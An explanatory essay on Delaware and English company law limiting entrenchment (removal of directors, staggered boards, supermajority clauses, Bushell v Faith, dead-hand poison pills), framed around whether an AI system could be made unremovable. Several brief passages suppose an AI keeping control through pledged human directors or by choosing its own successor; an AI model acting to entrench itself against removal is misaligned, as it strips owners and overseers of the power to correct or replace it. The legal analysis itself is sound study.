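# Entrenched Control: The Legal Limits on Making an AI Unremovable

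## What makes a controller removable or unremovable?

In company law, entrenchment means arranging an organisation's rules so that the people who could normally remove whoever runs it, or change one of its rules, cannot. Founders use it to keep control of companies when they no longer own most of the shares, and boards use it against hostile bidders. An organisation's controller is the person, group or system that decides in practice what it does. Most controllers hold an office, such as director or chief executive, but a founder with most of the votes and no job title is also a controller. Most of the court cases on how far entrenchment can go come from Delaware, the US state where many of the largest American companies incorporate.

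An AI system could come to hold the same position. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person (a human being), so no AI can sit on a Delaware board. But human directors could hold the seats while a system made the decisions, and if the owners voted them out, their replacements might rely on the same system. Human controllers also die, fall ill or lose interest, whatever their founding documents provide. Software has no such natural end, so ending its control would require a rule that gives identified people the power to do so.

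### Who elects, instructs and removes whom

Stockholders own a corporation's shares and elect its directors, ordinarily at an annual meeting. The directors, acting together as the board, manage the business or oversee the people who do. The board usually chooses the officers, such as the chief executive, who run the company from day to day.

With some exceptions, section 141(k) of the statute lets holders of a majority of the shares remove a director with or without giving a reason. The board can ordinarily dismiss an officer. But stockholders cannot order the board to sell a factory or fire the chief executive. Those decisions belong to the directors, who owe the company and its stockholders legal (fiduciary) duties to act loyally and carefully. While directors meet those duties, Delaware courts defer to their business judgment, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*.

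A shareholder who dislikes how the directors run the company can sell the shares or vote the directors out. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for company disputes, made this point in a 1988 ruling that Chief Justice Seitz (2023) quoted at length in *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc*. Because the vote is one of the shareholder's two remedies, judges examine interference with it much more closely than an ordinary business mistake.

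Directors stay in office until they resign or the stockholders remove them or elect successors, so an election that nobody wins leaves the old board in place. This happened at UIP, a real estate services company in Washington whose two stockholders, Marion Coster and Steven Schwat, each owned half. In 2018 they blocked each other's motions at two meetings and elected nobody, so Schwat and two of the company's executives remained the board.

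### Statute, charter, bylaws, contract

Four kinds of rules determine who may do what in a corporation. In descending order of authority, they are statutes, the charter, the bylaws, and the company's contracts. If two conflict, the higher one prevails. The charter is the founding document that the company files with the state (in Delaware, it is called the certificate of incorporation). The bylaws are internal rules on matters such as meetings and elections.

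Section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law gives the management of the company to the board, except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The charter can transfer some of the board's powers to someone else. Under section 141(d), it can also give one director more votes than the others. On a board of five, a director with five votes can outvote the other four if they have one vote each.

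Under section 109, stockholders may adopt, amend and repeal bylaws. Chief Justice Seitz (2024) explained in *Ted D. Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech Inc* that a charter may give directors the same power, but stockholders keep theirs and can repeal bylaws the board adopts. Bylaws may cover almost any aspect of the company's business or the powers of its stockholders, directors and officers, provided they do not conflict with the statute or the charter. However, section 141(a) limits stockholder bylaws, so stockholders cannot use them to take over the board's job.

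Section 242 sets the procedure for amending the charter. For most amendments, the board must first adopt a resolution that proposes the change and declares it advisable, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must then approve it. If the change would damage the special rights of one class of shares, that class also votes separately. If the charter requires a higher vote for some decision, repealing that requirement takes the same higher vote. Stockholders cannot begin the process themselves, so the board can block an amendment by declining to propose it. This makes an entrenching rule much safer in the charter than in the bylaws.

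A contract ranks lowest of the four but can be the hardest to undo, because the company needs the other party's consent to change it. Founders have used stockholder agreements, which are contracts between a company and one or more of its owners, to keep vetoes over the board. Vice Chancellor Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*, noted that Delaware's legislature broadly validated such terms in section 122(18), which applies despite section 141(a). The order of authority is still the same, because these contracts can limit the board now that a statute allows it.

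Much of the General Corporation Law consists of default rules, which apply only where the company has not chosen something else. A mandatory rule binds the company whatever its charter, bylaws or contracts provide. The wording usually shows which kind a rule is. A phrase such as "unless the certificate of incorporation otherwise provides" marks a default and names the document where the company must make the change. The rule that directors must be human has no such phrase. Some provisions mix the two. For example, a board normally needs a majority of its directors present to act, and the bylaws may lower that number, but never below a third.

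### Lawful, and then fair

A control device survives review in a Delaware court only if the judge finds that the law authorises it, and then that the directors used it fairly. The judge presumes that a bylaw is valid, so anyone challenging its legality has to show that it could not operate lawfully in any circumstances. Fairness depends on what the particular directors did, when they did it and why.

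The fairness test goes back to *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971). Facing a fight for their seats, the Chris-Craft directors moved the annual meeting to an earlier date and a more remote place. Their defence was essentially that they had broken no statute or bylaw, which was true. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the original date, holding that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". Under *Schnell*, directors may not use lawful powers to keep themselves in office by obstructing the owners' vote.

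A second line of cases arose from takeovers. *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985) requires directors who resist a bid to show that they had reasonable grounds to believe the company was in danger and that their response was reasonable in relation to that danger.

The next case is *Blasius v. Atlas* (1988), the source of Chancellor Allen's remark about the two remedies. A dissident stockholder wanted to enlarge Atlas's board from seven members to fifteen and fill the eight new seats. The board quickly created two seats and appointed friendly directors to them, so that the dissident could no longer win a majority in one round. Allen accepted that the directors sincerely feared the dissident's plan would ruin the company, but he still ruled against them. Under *Blasius*, directors who act mainly to thwart a vote must have a compelling justification, even if they act in good faith. Their belief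 that they know better than the stockholders does not count as one.

Judges found the *Blasius* standard awkward because a court that demanded a compelling justification had usually already decided the case. In *Coster*, the Supreme Court folded *Schnell* and *Blasius* into *Unocal*. When a board interferes with an election, or with voting rights in a contest for control, the court now asks whether the threat was real and the directors' motives were proper. If so, it asks whether the response was proportionate and left the stockholders free to choose.

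A challenger does not always win under that test. After the deadlock at UIP, Marion Coster asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian, an outsider with power to break it. The board responded by selling a one-third stake for $41,289.67 to Peter Bonnell, a long-serving executive and one of the three directors. The sale reduced Coster's stake from half to a third and ended her case for a custodian. The Supreme Court let the sale stand. The company had long promised Bonnell shares, and a custodian with the broad powers Coster wanted would have triggered termination rights in contracts that UIP's revenue depended on.

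The owners of AIM ImmunoTech, a small drug company, got a different result in *Kellner*. In 2023 a group of investors tried for the third time to nominate directors, but new bylaws required extensive details about them and their associates. The board had a genuine worry, because the earlier campaigns had involved people with convictions for fraud and insider trading. One provision was a 1,099-word sentence, and the chairman testified that if the directors had read it line by line they "would still be in the meeting". The Supreme Court held that provision invalid because it was unintelligible. It found the other challenged bylaws lawful but refused to enforce them, because the board had adopted them to defeat the challenge and keep control.

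In 1998 the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a term in a poison pill, a plan that heavily dilutes an unwelcome buyer's stake, because the directors had breached their fiduciary duties. Justice Holland (1998), in *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro*, affirmed the result for the Delaware Supreme Court, but on the ground that the law did not authorise the term. That ground leaves other boards much less room to try the same thing than a ruling about the directors' conduct, which a board with better reasons might avoid.

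### Void and voidable acts

A void act has no legal effect, and neither later approval nor the passage of time can make it valid. A voidable act stands unless someone challenges it successfully, and the company may ratify it or argue that the challenger waited too long. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court changed the test for distinguishing the two (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026, *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*). The test is now whether the company could have reached the same result lawfully. If so, the act is only voidable, even if the company used an unlawful method.

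The case concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank that had signed an agreement giving its founder vetoes over a range of board decisions. The court did not decide whether the agreement violated section 141(a). It reasoned that the terms were voidable at worst, because the company could have put them in its charter. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), the claim failed because the stockholder sued nine years after the signing.

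Laster welcomed the change in *Dollens*, because a void act can bring down later acts that depend on it and seriously harm companies that relied on them in good faith. The drawback for owners is that an entrenching term in the wrong document can become secure if nobody sues in time. It is unsettled how far this applies to bylaws. The *Kellner* court had described an invalid bylaw as void from the start, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Moelis’ Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges* recommends that stockholders challenge suspect bylaws promptly.

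### Four questions for any control provision

Whatever form a control provision takes, the answers to four questions show most of what it does.

1. Who can remove the controller? A useful answer gives the number of votes required and identifies the people who hold them.
2. Who can change the removal rule? Stockholders can rewrite a bylaw on their own. They need the board's cooperation to amend the charter, and the other party's to amend a contract.
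3. When does the power expire? A clause that ends a control right on a set date or event is a sunset. At Goosehead, the insurance company in *Dollens*, the founders and other early owners had the right to name candidates for most of the board until their holding fell below 10% of the shares, so they could sell their majority and keep that right.
4. Which court or official can step in? The Court of Chancery can refuse to enforce an unfair rule, and it can appoint a custodian when divided stockholders fail to elect directors. Someone has to bring the case first.

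Larkspur Freight is an invented Delaware company with 1,000 shares, each carrying one vote. Vera, the founder and chief executive, owns 400, and employees and small investors own the other 600. Vera and two friends make up the board. All three stand for election every year, and holders of 501 shares can remove any of them at any time. On paper, Vera is easy to remove because the other owners have 99 more votes than they need.

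Now suppose only 350 of those 600 votes are cast, all against Vera. The removal vote fails because it needs a majority of all the shares, not just of the votes cast. Vera also wins the annual election by 400 to 350, because the candidate with the most votes takes the seat. A better-organised campaign might gather all 600 votes and succeed. But Larkspur's bank may demand immediate repayment of its loan if Vera leaves, and the company does not have the money. Vera is also the only person with the passwords to the system that plans the lorries' routes.

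Having 501 votes settles only the first question. Changing the loan clause requires the bank's agreement, and Vera's board would have to negotiate the change. The clause expires with the loan in 2036. A stockholder could argue in the Court of Chancery, relying on *Schnell*, that the directors asked for the clause to protect Vera. That argument would probably fail if the bank had insisted on the clause and Larkspur needed the money. The owners also couldn't justify a custodian by pointing to a deadlock like UIP's, because Larkspur's elections produce a winner every year.

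## Can a charter or bylaw stop owners from removing directors?

A Delaware corporation can make it slow and difficult for its owners to remove directors, but it cannot take the power away altogether. Between 2000 and 2017, the Court of Chancery ruled three times against clauses that went further than the statute allows. English law has a similar statute, but its highest court let a family company make one director practically impossible to remove.

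### The removal right and its exceptions

Section 141(k) lets holders of a majority of the shares remove any or all directors with or without cause, and cause means something serious. In *Rohe v. Reliance Training Network, Inc.*, Vice Chancellor Strine (2000) quoted a treatise whose examples of cause include gross misconduct or neglect, fraud, taking company money and incompetence, but not an unpopular strategy. A clause that limits removal to cause therefore protects an honest director whom the owners no longer want.

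Under an exception in the Delaware Code, stockholders can remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. The directors on such a board, which the statute calls classified, sit in two or three groups, and only one group faces election each year.

The statute also makes an exception for cumulative voting, in which each share carries one vote for every open seat and a stockholder may put all their votes on one candidate. This helps a minority win a seat, but without the exception a majority could remove the minority's director the next day. So if the owners want to remove only part of the board without cause, a director stays when the votes against removal would be enough to elect that director cumulatively. At Larkspur Freight, the invented company with 1,000 shares and three directors, 251 shares would guarantee one seat, so Vera, the founder,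 would be safe with her 400. But the other owners could still use 501 votes to remove all three directors at once, and Vera would have to win her seat back at the next election.

When the charter lets one class of stock elect its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause. This gives whoever holds the class a great deal of power, because the charter can also set those directors' terms and give them extra votes on the board. Strine concluded that the other voting stockholders can still take part in removing such a director for cause, because the restriction covers only removal without cause. He thought the likely reason was that no stockholder should have to put up with a director guilty of serious wrongdoing.

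### Directors named in the charter

Reliance Training Network, a Pittsburgh company that broadcast educational seminars, had a charter that listed its directors by name. Until late 1998 two of the founders, Christine Rohe and Constance Rohe Saxman, controlled nearly three quarters of the shares. Gilat Communications then invested $4 million for about 30% of the company and the right to appoint three of its seven directors. The charter said the board "shall be" the two Rohes, a third founder named Darrell Meador, the chief operating officer and Gilat's three appointees. The Rohes no longer had a majority of the votes, but the three founders together did.

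Meador and Gilat's directors later accused the Rohes of charging personal expenses to company credit cards and giving themselves, relatives and friends improper raises. In May 2000 Meador and Gilat voted the Rohes off the board for cause. The Rohes replied that the charter guaranteed their seats until at least January 2002, when the company was due to buy back Gilat's shares.

Strine held that a Delaware charter could not guarantee directors their seats. It may name the first directors, but only until the first annual meeting. After that, every director on an unstaggered board must stand for election each year. He treated the right to remove directors, like the right to elect them, as "a fundamental element of stockholder authority". The company's bylaw on removal was also invalid if it meant that stockholders could remove directors only where the charter or a stockholder agreement allowed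 it. The same rule would apply to a charter that seated directors pledged to follow an AI system, so the stockholders could replace them at the next annual meeting.

The Rohes would have had a better argument in Texas, where the company was incorporated until August 1999. Texas law at the time let the stockholders agree unanimously, in the charter or bylaws, on who the directors would be, how long they would serve and how they could be removed. Such an agreement lasted ten years unless it provided otherwise. But the Rohes had supported the move to Delaware, and Strine presumed they knew what they were choosing.

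Strine left stockholders free to promise one another how they will vote, so a contract between owners can protect a director from removal in a way that a charter cannot. But Gilat had made no clear promise to vote for the Rohes, and Delaware courts do not read an ambiguous agreement as preventing a majority from changing the board. Even a clear promise might not always bind. Strine imagined a stockholder who agrees to vote for a director for four years, and a director who then steals $250,000 from the company. He did not decide whether the promise would still bind, but noted that New York courts treat the director's honesty as a condition of such a deal.

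### Removal only for cause

VAALCO Energy, an oil company, gave up its staggered board but kept charter and bylaw clauses that allowed directors to be removed only for cause. When activist investors tried to unseat its directors in 2015, the board announced that any removal would be void, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016). Stockholders sued, and Vice Chancellor Laster ruled for them from the bench in *In re VAALCO Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2015).

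The judge read section 141(k) as a rule with two exceptions, neither of which applied to VAALCO. He saw nothing absurd in electing directors every year and letting owners remove them between elections only for cause, but the legislature had not permitted that combination.

VAALCO's best argument relied on section 141(d), which lets a company divide its directors into "1, 2 or 3 classes". If one class was enough, every board could be a classified board. Laster called the idea "somewhat oxymoronic" and found another explanation in a commentary on the 1974 amendments to the statute. The wording was probably meant to clarify that directors elected by a special class of stock do not count as an extra group. In any case, VAALCO had an ordinary board and wanted the benefit of a one-class classified board that it had never set up.

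The company also listed 179 other corporations with similar clauses and warned that a ruling against it would upset the market's expectations. Laster rejected this argument and blamed the problem on "people not reading the statute". The decision led VAALCO to settle promptly with the activists and replace several directors, according to *In re Vaalco Energy Inc Consolidated Stockholder Litigation*, a page by Labaton Sucharow, one of the law firms that brought the case.

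### Removal by two thirds

Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company, was on VAALCO's list. Its bylaws had allowed directors to be removed only for cause and only by holders of two thirds of the shares. In January 2016 the board deleted the for-cause requirement but kept the two-thirds requirement, which Harold Frechter, a stockholder, challenged.

In *Frechter v. Zier* (2017), Nutrisystem argued that section 141(k) provides only that a majority "may" remove directors, so a bylaw could require a larger vote. It said the legislature had written "shall" or "must" where it wanted to fix the necessary vote. Vice Chancellor Glasscock found this reading unnatural, because stockholders do not have to remove anybody and "may" gives them the choice. Nutrisystem's bylaw took that choice away from a simple majority, so it conflicted with the statute. Frechter had also accused the directors of entrenching themselves,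 but dropped that claim once he won on the text.

Glasscock did not consider a charter clause requiring a two-thirds vote to remove directors. Section 102(b)(4) lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does "for any corporate action", and the law firm Arnold & Porter concluded that this appears to cover removal. Zeberkiewicz and Norman (2017), in *Frechter v. Zier*, their commentary on the ruling, treat the section as a "bylaw excluder", meaning that bylaws cannot impose higher votes because the section names the charter as the place for them.

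A charter can probably require a higher vote to remove directors. Section 102(b)(4) expressly allows a charter to raise the number of votes, while no comparable section lets an unstaggered company add a requirement of cause. Strine did write in *Rohe* that neither charter nor bylaws could impair the removal right, and one of the clauses Laster struck down in *VAALCO* was in a charter, but neither judge was dealing with a higher vote.

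It would also be powerful, because Vera could block her own removal with 40% of the stock. At Larkspur, two thirds means 667 shares, and the other owners have only 600 between them. They could still vote her out at the annual election, where their 600 votes would beat her 400 if they all turned up, so the clause would protect her for a year at most. Staggering the board would lengthen that considerably.

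If courts extend the January 2026 *Moelis* ruling to bylaws, it may protect even a limit on removal that appears only in a bylaw. Nutrisystem could probably have put its two-thirds rule in its charter, so an old bylaw of the same kind might be voidable rather than void, and survive because nobody challenged it in time.

### Staggered terms and supermajority votes

Delaware has allowed staggered boards since 1899. The charter, the company's first bylaws or a later bylaw approved by the stockholders can create one, so a sitting board cannot create one alone. *DE Supreme Court Rejects Stockholder-Proposed Bylaw Amendment* (Reder, 2011) explains that a challenger has to win at two annual meetings to gain a majority on a board with three groups of directors. Up to 13 months may pass between meetings. Few hostile bidders will keep an offer open that long, according to *Delaware Court Invalidates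 Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016).

In 2010, the industrial gas company Air Products tried to shorten the wait at Airgas, a competitor it wanted to buy. Airgas had nine directors in three groups. At the annual meeting, Air Products won three seats and proposed a bylaw to move the next meeting up to January, which would cut the incumbents' terms by eight months. Holders of 45.8% of the shares entitled to vote supported the bylaw, enough to pass it under the ordinary rules. But Airgas's charter required 67% to change the staggered board or to adopt a bylaw inconsistent with it.

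The Court of Chancery upheld the new date because the charter ended terms at the annual meeting "in the third year" after a director's election, and January 2011 was in that year. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. It read the charter as giving directors terms of about three full years, so the bylaw amounted to removing them early without the 67% vote.

A company can abandon a staggered board by amending its charter, after which the owners may remove directors without cause. A director of Citadel challenged this in *Roven v. Cotter* (1988), arguing in effect that he was entitled to the protection he had when he was elected. The Court of Chancery rejected his argument because directors have no vested right to finish their terms. Owners may still struggle to make this change, since the board has to propose the amendment first and the charter may require a supermajority, such as two thirds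 of the votes, to approve it.

Supermajority rules in bylaws are also lawful, but easier to get around. One company's bylaws required an 80% vote to change the article that set the size of the board, but not to change the article containing that requirement. In *Frankino v. Gleason* (1999), a stockholder with 55% repealed the 80% rule by simple majority, enlarged the board and filled the new seats. The court upheld the repeal and the changes to the board. Zeberkiewicz and Norman advise companies to require the same supermajority to change the supermajority bylaw itself. For a supermajority rule in a charter, the statute provides that protection automatically.

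The law also limits how much power directors can keep for themselves. In *Lions Gate v. Image Entertainment* (2006), the Court of Chancery voided a charter clause that would have let the directors amend the charter without stockholder approval, according to Morris James' *Court of Chancery Rejects Invalid Bylaw And Charter Provisions*.

### Bylaws that get in a challenger's way

Directors can make the removal rule harder to use without changing it. Courts then ask the two questions from the previous section, whether the law authorises the bylaw and whether the directors acted fairly. Nutrisystem's two-thirds rule failed on the first question. It was invalid on its face, so good reasons for adopting it could not have saved it. Other bylaws are lawful in themselves but unenforceable because of why or when a board adopted them.

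In *Chesapeake Corporation v. Shore*, Strine (2000) struck down Shorewood Packaging's supermajority bylaw for the second reason. Shorewood and a competitor, Chesapeake, agreed that they should merge but not on who should run the combined company. When Chesapeake made an all-cash offer and set out to replace Shorewood's directors, the board required a two-thirds vote for stockholders to amend the bylaws, and later lowered it to 60%. Management controlled 24% of the shares, so Chesapeake would have needed about 79% of the remaining stock to reach 60%. Strine found that the directors mainly wanted to make themselves harder to unseat. They had shown only a modest threat to stockholders and had offered no real-world evidence that a challenger could win the vote.

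Advance-notice bylaws are more common. They require a stockholder who plans to nominate directors to tell the company by a deadline and supply information about the candidates. Courts generally accept these bylaws because the board and other voters need time to consider the candidates, but applying them can cause problems. In *Lerman v. Diagnostic Data* (1980), the bylaw required 70 days' notice, but the board announced the meeting only 63 days ahead, so nobody could comply. In *Hubbard v. Hollywood Park* (1991), the board changed an important company policy after the nomination deadline, and the court ordered it to let stockholders nominate candidates anyway.

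Courts are unlikely to help a challenger who misses a reasonable deadline. In the 2023 opinion that settled *Coster v. UIP*, Seitz described how the newspaper company Lee Enterprises rejected nominations that did not follow its bylaw. The board had applied clear, long-standing requirements evenly, and the bidder could have met them by starting earlier. Directors may also delay meetings that stockholders request. The Delaware Supreme Court noted, in its ruling on Quickturn's poison pill, that the Court of Chancery had upheld a Quickturn bylaw that delayed such a meeting by 90 to 100 days.

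*Coster* concerned a sale of shares, but its test now also governs bylaws, and the directors bear the burden of proof. The Court of Chancery first approved UIP's sale because the price was fair, but the Supreme Court sent the case back because a fairly priced sale can still interfere with an election. The sale survived the second appeal partly because it left Marion Coster some influence. The other two owners, Steven Schwat and Peter Bonnell, did not always agree and had no duty to vote together, so she could hold the swing vote. The board could also have given Schwat outright control by giving him an extra share, but chose not to.

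By contrast, a board that fixes an election's result in advance is likely to lose in court. In *Pell v. Kill* (2016), a company with a staggered board of eight expected a contest for three seats. The board cut the number of seats up for election to one, which guaranteed the incumbents a majority however shareholders voted. The court blocked the plan, rejecting the explanation that a smaller board would be cheaper and more efficient.

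AIM ImmunoTech's advance-notice bylaws failed on both grounds in *Kellner* (2024). One provision, which ran to 1,099 words, was invalid on its face. The others were lawful but unenforceable because of the directors' motives. A different board could probably adopt some of the lawful ones if it had no challenger in sight and an honest reason for wanting the information. Ted Kellner's candidates still did not get onto AIM's board. He had given misleading answers to some of its questions, and the Supreme Court granted no further relief.

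### Bushell v Faith

The result was very different in an English case between a brother and his two sisters. Their company owned a block of flats in Southgate, London, and each sibling held 100 of its 300 shares. In the late 1960s the sisters, Mrs Bushell and Dr Bayne, voted to remove their brother, Mr Faith, as a director.

The Companies Act 1948 seemed to allow the sisters to remove Mr Faith. Section 184 let a company remove a director by ordinary resolution, whatever its articles said. An ordinary resolution needs more than half of the votes cast. (The articles are an English company's main internal rules and cover most of what an American charter and bylaws cover.) But this company's article 9 gave a director facing removal three votes per share on that resolution, so Mr Faith had 300 votes to his sisters' 200, and the resolution failed.

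The same arithmetic works with much smaller holdings. A director with three votes per share needs just over a quarter of the shares to defeat everyone else combined, and a director with 99 votes per share needs just over 1%.

Mrs Bushell won at trial before Mr Justice Ungoed-Thomas, who thought the article would make a mockery of the law. She lost in the Court of Appeal. In 1970 the House of Lords, then the highest court, also ruled for her brother, with Lord Morris dissenting.

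Parliament kept the removal right in section 168 of the Companies Act 2006. Shareholders can remove a director by ordinary resolution at a meeting, with 28 days' notice to the company, and the director has a right to be heard. The section overrides any agreement between the company and the director. It no longer mentions the articles, but the usual view is that they still cannot abolish the right. Parliament did not reverse *Bushell v Faith*.

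The sisters' other option was to repeal article 9, which required a special resolution passed by three quarters of the votes. They had only two thirds. Mr Faith's votes were not tripled for this decision, but his ordinary 100 were enough to block it. With 75% of the shares between them, the sisters could have deleted the article and then removed him.

Section 22 of the 2006 Act can close that route as well, because it allows articles to set stricter conditions than a special resolution for changing some of their provisions. If the articles required every member's consent to repeal a weighted-vote clause, a director with a single share could block the repeal. Under section 22(3), the members can always amend the articles unanimously, but that is little help when the director is one of them. A court or other authority with the necessary power can also order a change.

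The government brought section 22 into force on 1 October 2009, except for subsection (2), which would have allowed entrenchment only in a company's original articles or by unanimous agreement later. Without that subsection, a company can apparently add an entrenching provision by the usual three-quarters vote, even if the remaining shareholders object.

### Does the English removal right still mean anything?

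In *Bushell v Faith*, Lord Upjohn said that section 184 only made an ordinary resolution sufficient to remove a director. He reasoned that Parliament had always let companies decide how many votes a share carried, and could have required one vote per share on removal if it had wanted to. Lord Donovan agreed, adding that many small companies are really family partnerships whose members may want to prevent a family quarrel from spreading to the boardroom. He also pointed out that the section still applied to companies quoted on the stock exchange.

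On this reading, shareholders' right to remove directors still has some effect. English articles cannot require cause or a two-thirds vote for removal, so they cannot directly copy VAALCO's or Nutrisystem's clauses. A director's employment contract cannot prevent removal either, although the company may have to pay compensation. Shareholders can use the right in full if their company never adopted a weighted-vote clause.

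Lord Morris thought the majority had let the company do indirectly what the statute forbade. He accepted that some shares carry more votes than others, including in votes on removal, but Mr Faith's shares carried extra votes only when somebody tried to remove him. He thought an article with that effect was the same as one that made the director irremovable.

Lord Morris was more persuasive about the purpose of the section. A right that shareholders can use "notwithstanding anything in its articles" means little if an article can guarantee that the removal vote fails. The majority's strongest reply is that the limit Lord Morris wanted is easy to avoid. A founder who cannot have three votes per share on removal can ask for three votes per share on everything, which both sides accepted as lawful, and end up with more power than Mr Faith had.

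*Rohe*, *VAALCO* and *Frechter* leave open whether a Delaware charter could copy article 9, because they concerned fixed seats, cause and the size of the majority, not the number of votes attached to a share. Section 212(a) of the General Corporation Law lets a charter give a share more or less than one vote "on any matter", in which case majorities are counted by votes instead of shares. A founder could argue that removal is one such matter. The other owners would cite *Frechter* to argue that the clause leaves them no real power to remove directors.

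## Why did courts strike down dead-hand poison pills?

A dead-hand poison pill lets a company's owners vote out the board but stops the new directors from selling the company, which is probably what the owners elected them to do. Only the old directors and any successors they approve can cancel the pill. Delaware judges ruled against two such devices in 1998, largely because the companies' charters didn't authorise them. Federal judges upheld similar pills under Georgia law in 1997 and Pennsylvania law in 1998.

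### How the pill works

Toll Brothers, a builder of luxury homes, adopted its pill on 12 June 1997. Nobody was trying to buy the company, whose shares were trading at about $18. But home builders were expanding by taking over firms in other regions, and the directors thought Toll Brothers might become a target. Jacobs (1998), in *Carmody v. Toll Brothers, Inc*, a ruling of the Delaware Court of Chancery, described how the plan would operate:

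1. The company gave stockholders one "right" for each share they owned. At first they could not use or sell the rights separately from the shares.
2. The rights became usable ten business days after a buyer announced that it had 15% of the shares, or launched an offer that would take it to 15%.
3. Once a buyer reached 15%, every other stockholder could buy new Toll Brothers stock at half price. If the buyer then merged the two companies, they could buy the buyer's own stock at half price instead.
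4. The board could redeem (cancel) the rights. If it never did, they lasted ten years, until 12 June 2007.

Suppose Larkspur Freight, the invented company with 1,000 shares, adopts a pill with the same trigger and exempts the 400 shares that Vera, its founder, already owns. A rival then buys 150 shares at the market price of $100 each. The pill lets the holders of the other 850 shares buy two new shares at $50 for each one they own. If they all do, Larkspur issues 1,700 new shares. The rival's stake falls from 15% to less than 6%, and the value of its shares falls from $15,000 to about $10,300.

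Few buyers would accept that loss, so a bidder normally makes its offer conditional on the board redeeming the rights. The directors can therefore veto a sale that the stockholders could otherwise agree to by selling their shares. *Dead End* (Regan, 1999), a law review note on the Toll Brothers case, reports that more than 2,000 companies had pills by May 1998.

### Why Delaware allowed pills

Household International, a financial services group, adopted one of the early poison pills in 1984. Its directors approved the plan by fourteen votes to two. One of the two opponents, John Moran, chaired Household's largest stockholder and had been discussing a buyout of the company. He sued, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supported him, predicting that the plan would deter almost all hostile offers.

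The Delaware Supreme Court upheld a poison pill in *Moran v. Household Intern., Inc* (1985), which is still the basis for pills in the state. The judges found authority for the plan in section 157 of the General Corporation Law, which allows a company to issue rights to buy its stock, and in the board's general power to manage the business. They rejected Moran's argument that section 157 was only for raising money, because nothing in its wording or history limited it in that way.

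The judges also relied on the stockholders' power to replace the board. A bidder could make an offer while asking stockholders to remove the directors and elect new ones who would redeem the rights. Household's pill had a 20% trigger, but witnesses described challengers who had won control with less than 10% of the shares by persuading other owners to vote with them. The Supreme Court of Delaware therefore expected the pill to have little effect on these campaigns, called proxy contests. It added that directors could not arbitrarily refuse an actual bid, because a court would review their decision under *Unocal*.

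That review gave bidders little help. Jacobs recounted that judges in the late 1980s were very reluctant to order boards to redeem pills, because pills often led to auctions that raised the price. Bidders therefore relied on elections, combining an offer for the shares with a proxy contest. Courts let boards postpone some of these contests to look for a better deal, but did not let them decide the outcome in advance, as the directors in *Blasius* had tried to do. A dead-hand clause was likely to make winning such a contest pointless for the bidder.

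### Who was a Continuing Director?

Toll Brothers' plan let only "Continuing Directors" redeem the rights. It defined them as directors who were on the board before the company signed the plan, and later directors whose nomination or election a majority of the Continuing Directors had recommended or approved. The definition excluded the hostile buyer and its associates and nominees.

Including approved successors kept the clause from weakening as the original directors retired. The incumbents could pass on the power to people they trusted until the pill expired, much as an AI system might keep control by choosing its own successor.

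Toll Brothers also had a staggered board, so a bidder would have needed to win two annual elections to take six of the nine seats. The three remaining incumbents could then have refused to redeem the rights. Replacing them too could have left shareholders worse off, because there would have been no Continuing Directors left and nobody could have redeemed the rights before 2007.

### The Toll Brothers ruling

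James Carmody, a stockholder, sued before any bidder appeared. The company argued that he had sued too early, because the clause could do harm only if a bidder kept a fair offer open for more than a year, won two proxy contests and committed to a third. Jacobs thought few bidders would wait that long. He found that Carmody already had grounds to sue, because the clause could discourage offers and keep stockholders from electing a board with its full powers.

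The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, and he refused. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. Carmody had three valid claims under the statute:

- Section 141(d) requires the charter to state any difference in directors' voting powers. The Toll Brothers charter did not mention one.
- The same section reserves for stockholders the right to elect directors with special powers. The Toll Brothers board had given those powers to itself.
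- With nothing in the charter to allow it, the clause interfered with the board's power under section 141(a). A future board could not have arranged a sale without the consent of a few old directors.

Carmody made two more claims, both based on the directors' fiduciary duty of loyalty. The first relied on the *Blasius* rule against thwarting the stockholders' vote. Stockholders who wanted to accept a bid might have had to vote for directors who opposed it, since only those directors could redeem the pill. The second relied on *Unocal*, which later decisions interpreted to bar a defence that coerces stockholders or makes a successful proxy contest "realistically unattainable". Carmody had made a plausible case that the pill did both.

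The company compared its Continuing Directors to a board committee, which can receive exclusive power over a decision even if the charter doesn't mention it. Jacobs rejected the comparison because the board that creates a committee can abolish it, as can later boards, but no later board could have abolished the Toll Brothers clause while the pill lasted.

Jacobs had only allowed the lawsuit to continue, and he expressly left open whether a dead-hand clause lasting a few months would be lawful. But lawyers soon treated the decision as a final ruling. FindLaw's *Corporate and Securities Update*, a law firm's overview of pill cases, reported that the court had struck the clause down and left the rest of the pill in force.

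### Quickturn and the six-month bar

The Delaware Supreme Court ruled on a short restriction five months later. Quickturn Design Systems led the market in machines for testing computer chip designs. Its competitor Mentor Graphics could not sell such machines in the United States because Quickturn had won a series of patent rulings against it. Buying Quickturn would solve that problem, and in the summer of 1998 its shares were cheap because of a slump in Asian sales. In August Mentor offered $12.125 a share in cash, about 50% above the market price but 20% below the price in February. It also began a campaign to replace Quickturn's board.

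Quickturn's board had eight members, seven of them independent. They met three times, studied their bankers' valuations and concluded that Mentor's offer was too low. They also replaced the dead-hand clause in the company's existing pill with a "no-hand" clause. Under the new clause, a board with a newly elected majority could not redeem the pill for six months if doing so would help a buyer who had nominated or backed any of the new directors. Combined with a bylaw that delayed stockholder meetings, this would have delayed Mentor's takeover by at least nine months.

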